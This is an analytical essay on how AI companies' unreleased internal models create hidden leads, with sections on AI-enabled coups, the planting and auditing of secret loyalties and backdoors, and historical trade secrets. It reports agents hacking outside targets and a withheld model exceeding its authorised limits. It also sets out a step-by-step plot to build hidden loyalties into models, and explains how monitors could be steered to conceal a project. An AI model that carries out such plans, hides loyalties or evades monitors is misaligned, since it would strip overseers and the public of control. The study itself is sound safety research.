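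If a developer keeps a model in-house, outsiders can't distill it because they can't query it. Rivals also take longer to learn what is possible, though secrets can still leak through departing staff or theft. How much this extends a lead depends on how much followers rely on distillation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes Chinese companies have started to fall behind since Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, but he offers no measurements.

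### The months before release

Epoch and others can only test a model once they have access to it, so their figures leave out the time a developer spends using it privately. A little algebra shows when this matters. Let P be the public lead, meaning the number of months between the leader's release of some capability and the follower's. Let h be the number of months each company had the capability in-house before releasing it. Then

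true lead = P + h(leader) − h(follower)

If both companies hold their models back for four months, the delays cancel out and the gap between their public release dates equals the leader's true lead. Both companies are then four months ahead of everyone who has to wait for a release. If only the leader holds back, the public dates understate its lead by four months.

Four months is a realistic figure for a hidden lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites an October 2026 post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected partners had an early version from April, through Project Glasswing. An open-weight developer that publishes each model as soon as it is ready and trails the public frontier by four months would have been about eight months behind Anthropic's own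 staff. That is within Amodei's range for Chinese models, although he does not say whether he was counting released or unreleased models.

Mythos may be atypical, since Anthropic worried more than usual about the model's hacking ability. But the calculation needs only two dates, and companies rarely publish one of them.

### Evidence of stronger models in-house

The boldest recent claim about hidden capability is still Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful models internally. The sources, whom Mills describes as familiar with the companies' internal debates, say that many employees no longer think these models can be released safely, and that people at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. But they also say the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

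Two dozen sources are much stronger evidence than one, and neither company disputed the gap in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The report is weak evidence of how large the lead is, because it gives no test scores or dates for the models, and "far more powerful" could mean almost anything. Its sources are familiar with the debate but may not have used the models. Some of the employees fear that executives will put profit before safety, which would give them a reason to emphasize how strong the models are. In August, Anthropic had described its internal Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Perhaps the company made a great deal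 of progress in three months, or perhaps the two descriptions are based on different measures.

Mathematics provides evidence that outsiders can check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many included formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version.

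Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Volunteers checked it in a day, though Hindustan Times had expected that this could take weeks. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how they did it. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement, and several independently written programs checked the proof itself. The communities declared full confidence in it.

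This is about as strong as verification gets for a result this large. The certificate covers the original hypothesis but does not mention the more general version that Alpöge also claims. IBTimes Australia cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that nobody yet fully understands the argument. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The certificate settles whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't measure the gap between internal and public models. Measuring that would require giving the best public model the same problem, amount of compute and mathematician. Without that comparison, the proof could reflect a much better model, or a somewhat better one with an enormous amount of compute and an expert guide. Mathematics also suits this kind of search unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so a large gap there may not mean a large gap in running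 a business. The two sets of results do support the conclusion that both companies had unreleased models capable of serious research. Their hidden lead over the public therefore looks larger than any hidden lead one has over the other.

A developer can also gain a private advantage when it shelves a release. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. That is a good reason not to sell the model, but OpenAI can still run it while customers are left with the older one.

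Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company is *not* doing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and be spending its six-week delay on later stages of their development, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic's listing prospectus, filed on 26 October, is better evidence. It already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a company that misstates facts to investors runs a legal risk, so something was probably postponed, though the dates come only from Anthropic.

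### The RSA-2048 rumours

In late November 2026, a rumour that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048 tested how much outsiders can find out about an unannounced capability. RSA-2048 is an encryption standard that protects bank transfers, websites and government messages. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a 617-digit number into its two prime factors.

Khaama Press, citing Alex Thorn, head of research at the investment firm Galaxy Digital, traces the rumour to about 15 November. It first concerned cryptocurrencies and later RSA. On 29 November Elon Musk replied to a post about it, "I've heard this from a few people", but he named no company and gave no evidence. The next day, Germany's federal office for information security said that its cryptographers were reviewing the claim intensively and that it would give no assessment until they had finished, according to Reuters' *German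 cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) carried a headline saying that the agency "warns" RSA may have been cracked, although the agency had said only that it was reviewing the claim.

No AI company had publicly claimed the feat, and the denials came from outside experts. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, called some of the speculation about AI labs "blown up" and some of it "flat out wrong". The technology chief of Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, said that no mathematical attack would break RSA at real-world sizes on an ordinary computer. These were informed opinions, but nobody outside the companies could inspect everything they had.

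There was no evidence that anyone had broken RSA-2048. The closest public achievement involved an 896-bit challenge number, which Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had factored in September with help from Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography's Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team* (2026). By the standard formula for the fastest known method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times more work. More chips would not have closed that gap, so anyone who had broken RSA-2048 must have found a new method.

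Some of the excitement had a real discovery behind it, though one unrelated to RSA. On 16 November Anthropic had privately sent several cryptographers results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking, and that it would not endanger systems in use. That weekend 21 cryptographers launched a website for a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, with a statement marked as forthcoming. Weis posted the link without explanation, and people guessed at what it meant.

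Anthropic published four papers on the Monday night, with results that, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, came from an internal research version of Claude. The review group published its own assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattices with a particular kind of structure. If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the time the attack needs grows roughly as

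n^O(log n)

This growth is far slower than cryptographers had expected, so in theory bigger blocks add much less security than they had thought. But the current standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which makes this attack require more computation. Against even the smallest version of the standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer, many more than the attacks already known. The group also reports that Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

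The group expects others to improve the attack, but cannot predict whether the improvements will reach real systems. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Martin reports that one of the affected standards protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, so the attention is justified. The checking is also less complete than it was for the Riemann proof. Lean confirms that the proofs follow from their formal statements, but Anthropic acknowledges that only AI models have compared those statements with the papers.

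The rumour was right that an unreleased model had found something new in cryptography, but wrong about what it had found and how dangerous it was. By Thorn's dating, the talk started a day before Anthropic sent out its drafts, so the drafts can't fully explain it. Outsiders learned that something existed well before they got good information about it, which came only when Anthropic chose to publish. The Block reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why it had fallen to "random folks like me" to reassure people.

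Anthropic's papers do not refute the rumour about RSA, since they describe what Anthropic found and not everything that every company has tried. A company that can break RSA-2048 could prove it by publishing two prime numbers, which anyone with a laptop could multiply together, but a company that can't break it has no comparable way to prove that. The same asymmetry applies to many hidden capabilities. Aaronson had also heard rumours of further-reaching breaks that would be dangerous if real, and the papers don't settle those either. RSA-2048 is very probably intact, because there is no sign of a break and experts find one implausible. It would be harder to be that confident about a capability that fewer people understand.

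### Why developers may release less

A company may keep a model to itself for commercial reasons as well as for safety. In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argues that the best strategy depends on the size of the lead. A company far ahead of everyone can sell access to its model at a high markup. If several companies are about even, competition drives that price down, and the profit comes from products built on the models. A company with a narrow lead, as he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have, may do best to keep its newest model private and use it to build products that competitors can't match using older models.

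His argument works best in software, where a company can turn a better model into a better product within weeks. It would be less persuasive in medicine, for example, where the developer would need years of trials and a sales force before its better model earned any money. By then its rivals would have caught up, so the developer would have done better to charge a drug company for access.

Releasing a model also takes people away from research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists some of the work involved: filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal and press work, and extra training in skills that customers want but the company's own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel, who wants a rule tying internal use of a model to its public release, also thinks that new models may become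 so unpopular as they replace workers that companies will prefer to improve them privately.

He adds that a company expecting to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would earn much more in the long run by getting there first than by selling a little more access today. How much this sways a company depends on how soon it expects to get there. If each round of AI research still yields smaller gains than the last, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a few extra months of private use are valuable but not decisive. They would be worth far more to a company that thought runaway acceleration was a year away.

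Developers also need revenue, which gives them a reason to release their best models. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News, and its new shareholders will expect growth. Kantrowitz concedes that withholding the best models would probably wipe out the companies' income from selling access. In an interview that month, Sam Altman rejected the idea of withholding them, saying he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands". The companies' behaviour so far is consistent with this incentive. Tech Trenches points out that during the months when Anthropic was issuing warnings, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of two other models, Fable and Mythos, ten days before the listing.

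Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their models. If a company refuses to sell a model when rivals are only a few months behind, one of them will soon sell an equally good one, and the company will have lost customers without keeping the capability scarce.

But the product on sale need not be the best model. Mills describes one idea under discussion: companies would keep frontier models internal, and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. That would fit Kantrowitz's logic and also satisfy shareholders. The most likely outcome is therefore that companies release each model some months after their staff begin using it, by which time the staff have moved on to the next. Withholding the models entirely would cost too much while several companies are close in capability. A four-month delay costs much less, and Anthropic has already shown that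 it can afford one.

### What a four-month gap becomes when progress speeds up

Like any time lead of fixed length, a rolling gap covers more progress when the pace rises. Patel expects this to happen, and it is easy to put numbers to it. Take the pace of progress in late 2026 as the unit, so that one month of work now produces one month's worth of progress. Suppose the pace doubles every year. After t years it is 2^t, and a gap of T years contains all the progress made in the last T years:

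gap at time t = ∫ 2^u du, from u = t − T to u = t

= 2^t × (1 − 2^(−T)) / ln 2

For a gap of four months, T is one third. Multiplying by 12 turns the answer into months of progress at the late-2026 pace.

| Years from now | Pace of progress | Worth of a four-month gap | Worth of an eight-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 1 | 2 | 7.1 months | 12.8 months |
| 2 | 4 | 14.3 months | 25.6 months |

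The figures in the first row are below four and eight because progress was slower in the preceding months. After two years, staff who get each model four months early would be more than a year ahead of the public, measured at 2026's pace of progress. If the delay also doubled to eight months, as Patel suspects it might, they would be about two years ahead.

The yearly doubling is an assumption for the example. If the pace of progress held steady, a four-month gap would stay worth four months, and if progress slowed, the gap would be worth less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claims that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, but a few months is too short to establish a doubling time, and he was arguing for a slowdown. An outsider who tracked only release dates would see the same four-month delay in every row of the table.

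## What could a few people do with a system that only they can use?

Someone who wants to seize power, or to keep it illegally, needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to carry them out, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the electricity running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

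Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. A leader has to win and keep people's loyalty, but an engineer can train an AI system to obey. If AI systems and robots can do the work of soldiers and officials, the leader no longer needs anyone who might refuse. The analysis concerns AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Nobody had such a system in 2025 or has shown one since, though AI has become much better at hacking.

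### The routes to power

Forethought describes three things that would make a coup easier. The first is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader, which a government could end up with even if nobody planned a coup. Suppose an army rushes to buy combat robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would then obey an illegal order from the head of state.

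If a few people had exclusive access to the best AI system, they could have better weapons, hacking and political advice than anyone who might oppose them. The systems that an army or ministry buys could also have secret loyalties, most probably to an executive of the company that built them. Exclusive access and secret loyalties make each other easier to achieve. An executive whose AI researchers obey only him can have them plant a secret loyalty, and a secretly loyal system can give him its full ability while doing worse work for everyone else.

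Once an army relies on autonomous weapons, a plotter could take control of them by being the commander they obey, by having a secret loyalty built into them, or by hacking them. He wouldn't need all of them, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. A company with automated factories could instead build its own force of drones. This is the only military route that works even if the state has bought no autonomous weapons.

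AI could also help with older ways of seizing power. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and elected leaders have often weakened courts and legislatures without using soldiers. With a large AI workforce, such a leader could tailor messages to voters, watch far more people, prosecute opponents selectively and search the constitution for loopholes. The AI could also replace officials who might leak the leader's plans or refuse to carry them out.

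### One route, step by step

The secret loyalties scenario involves all three risk factors. In this version, the plotter is the chief executive of the leading AI company.

| Step | Does it need sole access or secrecy? | Who could still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He replaces most research staff with AI systems that obey him | Neither, because he can present it as a way to save money and time | Staff, the board and investors |
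| 2. He has those systems build a hidden loyalty to himself into the next model | Both: he needs an unrestricted system that nobody else can use or watch him use | Anyone who sees the training data, code or usage logs, and the AI systems themselves if they have learned to refuse |
| 3. The loyal model helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on | Secrecy, and enough of a lead that outsiders' tools can't find the loyalty | Outside auditors, and rivals with models of similar ability |
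| 4. The armed forces buy weapons that these models design or control | Secrecy, and a position as the main supplier | Military buyers and legislators, who can insist on several suppliers |
| 5. He orders the weapons to act | Neither, because everyone can now see what is happening | The remaining human soldiers, forces with other suppliers' weapons, and anyone with a working off-switch |

The plot is probably easiest to stop at step 2. All the evidence is inside one company then, and one curious engineer with access to the logs might be enough to stop it. By step 5, stopping the plot may require fighting.

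The plan also has five steps, and a failure at any of them could stop it. If each step had an even chance of success and the steps were independent, the whole plan would work about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Those odds are invented, and the steps aren't independent, because a plotter who gets through step 2 has a very capable accomplice for the rest. Still, every step has to succeed, over what could be years. Forethought thinks many potential plotters would be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, obstacles are worth having even if a determined leader could remove them.

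### Who decides inside a company

Whether anyone can take the first two steps depends on who inside the company can use which models. Stix and colleagues consider three cases, in which an internal model is available to the whole company, to selected teams, or to only a few leaders. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice misuse.

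Whoever assigns compute decides how much AI labour each project gets. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. An executive who redirected 1% of them could put about 300 agents to work day and night on a project without hiring anyone or explaining it to a team.

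Someone misusing such a system would want a model without safeguards. AI companies already make "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, for their own research. Staff who can retrain a model may be able to make one themselves. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access for themselves by arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. It also expects that employees would find this hard to prevent.

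Employees have power of their own. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back in the job within a week. The staff were able to overrule the board that was supposed to supervise him because OpenAI couldn't run without them. The same threat would be much less effective at a company where AI systems did most of the research.

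According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but AI systems do nearly all the checking of other AI systems' work. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, staff read about one in a million of all transcripts. That may be enough if the monitors pick out the right ones, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

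Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents that pursue goals of their own, but these figures also matter if a company's leader is dishonest. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the big decisions, and they include the people Forethought is worried about. If one of these people could also change what the monitors flag, they could hide a project from almost everyone else at the company.

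### Gaining power without anyone noticing

Stix and colleagues describe how a small group could gain this kind of power gradually. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system, perhaps to prevent leaks. They may have bad intentions from the start, or they may begin with ordinary company business and drift into misusing the system. It writes persuasive material for them, predicts how particular people will react and plans complicated schemes. Corporate wrongdoing normally involves assistants, lawyers and accountants, who leave a paper trail and can testify, but this group needs hardly any of them.

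In the worst case, the group uses its advantage against an elected government. In another, the company gains power without anyone planning it. Governments come to depend on its systems for important work, officials get used to asking for its advice, and decisions that elected politicians used to make gradually move to the company.

Stix and colleagues think outsiders could miss all this, because a company that advances through better software doesn't need to build new data centres or place conspicuous orders for chips. They assume very fast progress from software alone, but the best estimate so far suggests that the feedback loop in which AI improves the software used to build better AI is still too weak to sustain itself. A project big enough to change a country's politics would also probably take so much compute from other researchers or paying customers that they would complain.

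### Planting a hidden loyalty

Some hidden behaviours are easy to plant. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish basic backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off some bad behaviour, from sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model works out for itself how to help its principal (the person or group it serves) in many different situations. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used just 250 malicious documents to plant backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did something similar from outside DeepSeek, by placing text in public code repositories that the company later used to train its R1 model. This let users get around the model's safety rules.

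Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone else's behalf. This may soon change. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at AI companies have already tried to hack government websites and other firms, which takes a good deal of independence. None of these attempts shows loyalty to a person, however.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built something between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty. They further trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, a user with extreme views was considering violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, and the model encouraged it. In other, similar conversations, the user's extreme views were missing or the politician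 was different, and the model refused.

All three models learned the loyalty. They encouraged the user in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user expressed no extreme views and at most 1% of conversations about another politician. Their answers to ordinary requests hardly changed. A fourth model, trained without the examples of refusal, was much less precise and also acted for the wrong politician 19% of the time.

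### Finding one

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty using only the models' output, which is called a black-box audit. They used five simple techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. When the auditor didn't know whom the model served, these techniques never detected the loyalty in 1,350 attempts on the three main models, even if the auditor knew what triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best success rate was 17%, from direct questions to the middle-sized model, and many techniques still found nothing. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from normal ones without the name.

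Checking the training data worked better. A small AI model read samples of the conversations and rated how worrying each one was. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although it was less precise at that level.

The loyalty also survived this dilution, and the models still acted on it in 55% to 65% of the relevant conversations. But Lamerton and Roger diluted the data by adding harmless conversations, so the model still saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times. They showed that a loyalty can survive added harmless data, but they didn't show that a few poisoned examples can create one. A simple trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples in the same setup. So the finding about 250 documents probably doesn't apply to secret loyalties, which seem to need much more data and give a data checker much more to find.

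Asking a model about its hidden aims is generally a poor way to discover them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to countries. Asking the models about these behaviours doesn't reveal them. Researchers can use the models to test their auditing methods.

A real auditor might do better than Lamerton and Roger's methods, none of which looked inside the model for signs of a hidden aim. Someone with access to the weights could do that. But a plotter inside the company might also control the data checks. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. It also treats it as an open question whether anyone can yet build a broad loyalty, in which the model decides for itself when to act and what to do.

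Most routes to a coup would require an AI with a broad loyalty to the plotter. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, the first being that someone is able to train the loyalty. He thinks defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. The experiments so far fit that view. They show that narrow loyalties are practical and hard to detect through conversation alone, but they don't show that anyone could hide a capable AI conspirator from people who can inspect everything.

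The closest known case in a real product came to light in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and said it happened because the model had information about who made it. Earlier that year, the press reported that Grok 3 had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. Outsiders could discover both because Grok was on sale, but only a company's own staff can make such discoveries about a model it keeps to itself.

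### Could a company really do it?

AI companies have no armies to fight a state with, and Paul Christiano doubted that anything smaller than a major country could turn a lead in AI into military victory. Forethought responds that plotters could take over the state's weapons instead of fighting its army. This response works only once armies rely on weapons that can act without soldiers. Until then, plotters could use a secret loyalty in a military AI system to mislead commanders or sabotage equipment, but not to occupy a capital.

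Employees also talk, and in November Axios heard about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. A plot would be harder to uncover, because hundreds of staff may know that a model exists while only two or three know about a hidden instruction in its training. But a planned coup is much more serious than an unreleased model. I expect many employees would break a confidentiality agreement to reveal one, so a plotter would have to keep them from finding out.

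Close rivals make exclusive access harder to get. If three companies have systems of similar ability, a government can use one company's model to check another's, and no executive has hacking tools or political advice far beyond everyone else's. Forethought considers the danger much greater with a single leading project, but still serious with several. Competition protects less against secret loyalties than against hacking and manipulation, because a rival's model can't inspect training data it never sees, and a company that sells weapons software could hide a loyalty in it without being ahead at everything.

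A private army would take time to build and would be hard to hide, because someone has to buy the motors, batteries and explosives, and suppliers keep records. Forethought imagines a company that already runs a huge, lawful robotics business and switches it to making weapons when the government tries to break up the company. Only the switch would then have to be quick and secret. But the company would first have to grow that large while the government could see it and stop it, which makes this the least convincing of the routes for the next few years.

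A chief executive may have little reason to attempt a coup, because dominating a large market can already bring great wealth and influence without the risk of prison. This makes market dominance a much more likely result of an AI lead than a coup. A coup is still possible later, since a dominant company facing a break-up has more to lose and more resources to fight it.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

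Forethought published its analysis a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Mythos made seizing power by hacking seem closer to some people who follow this debate. It also drew attention to a less ambitious approach: a small group might not need to capture an army's weapons if it could knock out communications or payment systems on the right day in a political crisis. With a model like Mythos, the group would need fewer skilled accomplices, so there would be fewer people who might refuse or reveal the plan. Seizing power through hacked weapons still depends on armies deploying autonomous weapons widely.

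Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Forethought had recommended almost exactly this approach, in which developers share strong hacking abilities first with the people who secure critical systems. The decision was sensible, but it meant that one private company chose who could protect themselves early, with no agreed public criteria. The next company in that position may choose less carefully, or may favour its friends.

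### Wealth and lobbying

A company can also gain a great deal of power without breaking any law. Stix and colleagues point out that AI workers can be copied, need no rest and don't bargain over pay. They think a few "superstar" firms with such workforces could outcompete businesses staffed by people in almost any industry they entered, faster than regulators could respond. The leading company could also use some of its profits to lobby for rules that hold back its competitors.

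Governments might come to depend on these companies as well. In many countries rich in oil or minerals, the state relies on that income and needs less tax from its citizens, so its leaders can ignore what those citizens want. Forethought suggests that the same could happen to a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies. Such a government would also hesitate to break up or heavily regulate those companies.

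The AI industry is already spending money on politics. In August 2025 a group of backers that included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of American political committees with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group with opposing views on AI regulation. This money buys ordinary political advertising, which doesn't depend on a secret model. For now, the two sides' spending also partly cancels out. If one company pulled far ahead, its rivals might no longer have the money to oppose it.

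Refusal to cooperate is a much weaker check on this kind of power. An engineer who would never help with a coup has no reason to refuse to improve a product, and a lobbyist who writes to Congress is doing an ordinary job. But the company's opponents can use competition law, the courts and elections, and they would probably have years to do so, unlike in a coup.

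## How long have technical secrets lasted?

A company can exploit a hidden lead in these ways only while the lead stays hidden. Nobody can say in advance how long that will be, but past attempts to keep valuable techniques secret have had very mixed results. A family of London doctors kept a simple pair of forceps secret for about a century. Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, locked his porcelain factory in a castle and still lost the recipe to a rival within ten years.

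### Selling the result without the method

The Chamberlens, a family of doctors, had forceps that could draw out a living child when labour had stalled. Other practitioners commonly fastened hooks in the child's head. White, in *The Obstetrical Forceps*, dates the invention to the first half of the seventeenth century and says it became generally known only in the first half of the eighteenth, after two other practitioners, Chapman and Giffard, had introduced a version. Donaldson (1912), in *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps*, counts three or four generations of Chamberlens who used the forceps before then.

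The family could sell its services without teaching competitors anything, because a healthy baby gives no clue to the tool that delivered it. The secret itself was harder to sell. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to find a buyer and tried to deliver the baby of a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day. He failed, and the woman died of a ruptured uterus. According to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*, Chamberlen quickly left France, translated Mauriceau's textbook into English and made a great fortune from his practice.

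The family also considered selling its secret to the state. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* quotes a letter about a man who found several of the instruments in a hidden closet in the Chamberlens' old house in Essex, along with a petition to the House of Commons. In the petition, the family lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that it would reveal its method for a sum of money. Such a sale is difficult because a buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it, and has little reason to pay once he has. A Dutch practitioner named Roonhuysen had more success with a secret lever for difficult births. According to a 1782 review of Herbiniaux's *A Treatise on Different Laborious Deliveries and on Polypi of the Uterus*, the lever was very profitable, both to him and to those who learned the secret from him or his successors.

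Porcelain is a more surprising case, because European buyers had the finished product and still couldn't work out how to make it. The Frick Collection dates Chinese manufacture to the seventh century and regular European imports to the mid-sixteenth. Matthew Martin's *The Philosopher's Stone* collects European theories of how porcelain was made. According to Marco Polo's book, the clay had to lie in the open for thirty or forty years. A Portuguese official wrote in 1516 that the Chinese ground up sea snails and eggshells and buried the paste for eighty or a hundred years. Arab writers had published fairly accurate descriptions by 1355, but the Europeans who tried to copy porcelain seem not to have used them.

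Saxons worked out how to make true porcelain in Dresden in 1708 or 1709. Augustus was holding an alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, under house arrest because people believed he could make gold. Böttger worked with Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a mathematician who had learned about very high temperatures by experimenting with burning lenses. Historians dispute which of them deserves the credit, and Martin thinks they probably succeeded together. Their mixture contained kaolin, the white clay that true porcelain needs. No European who had watched Chinese potters at work gave an accurate report until 1712, so the Saxons had reinvented the process without one.

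Augustus now had his own secret, and in 1710 he moved the new factory to a cliff-top castle at Meissen. MacTutor's *Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus and the White Gold* notes that experiments continued elsewhere in Europe. His first serious competitor, Claudius du Paquier, an official in Vienna, instead hired a painter, a kiln builder and the Meissen kiln master, Samuel Stöltzel, who had worked with Böttger since 1705 and brought the recipe for the paste. Du Paquier founded his factory in 1718.

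The recipe didn't make him rich, and by 1744 he was so deep in debt that he sold the factory to the empress. Martin says that almost none of the century's great porcelain factories could survive without state money, and that princes wanted them mainly as proof of their power. Meissen may have been an exception, since American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry* calls it an economic success by 1713.

### Two discoveries in cryptography

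For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. By the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to distribute all the keys they needed. James Ellis, who worked for the communications security branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had assumed like everyone else that sharing a key was unavoidable. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone about a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper can't subtract the noise, because only the receiver knows what it was.

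Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalls that he worked out in bed one night that the same thing was possible for written messages, if the recipient took part in the encryption. He proved it in an internal report in January 1970, but had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one on 20 November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns a message M into

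C = M^N (mod N)

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover M, but an eavesdropper would have to factor N first.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. They agree openly on two numbers, x and q. One chooses a secret number a and sends x^a (mod q), while the other chooses b and sends x^b (mod q). Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, and both get x^(ab) (mod q). With x = 5, q = 23, a = 6 and b = 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and both get 2. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret numbers from the ones sent.

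Academics in the United States were soon working on the same problem. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea in June 1976 and published Williamson's method that November. Williamson had thought of it much earlier but had written it up inside GCHQ only about three months before they published. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the system now called RSA, which encrypts with M^e (mod N), where e can be any suitable number. Cocks's method is the special case e = N. GCHQ had therefore been more than six years ahead on the idea and about three and a half years ahead on RSA.

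GCHQ remained publicly silent until December 1997, when it began releasing six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim. By then, the ideas he had published were the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

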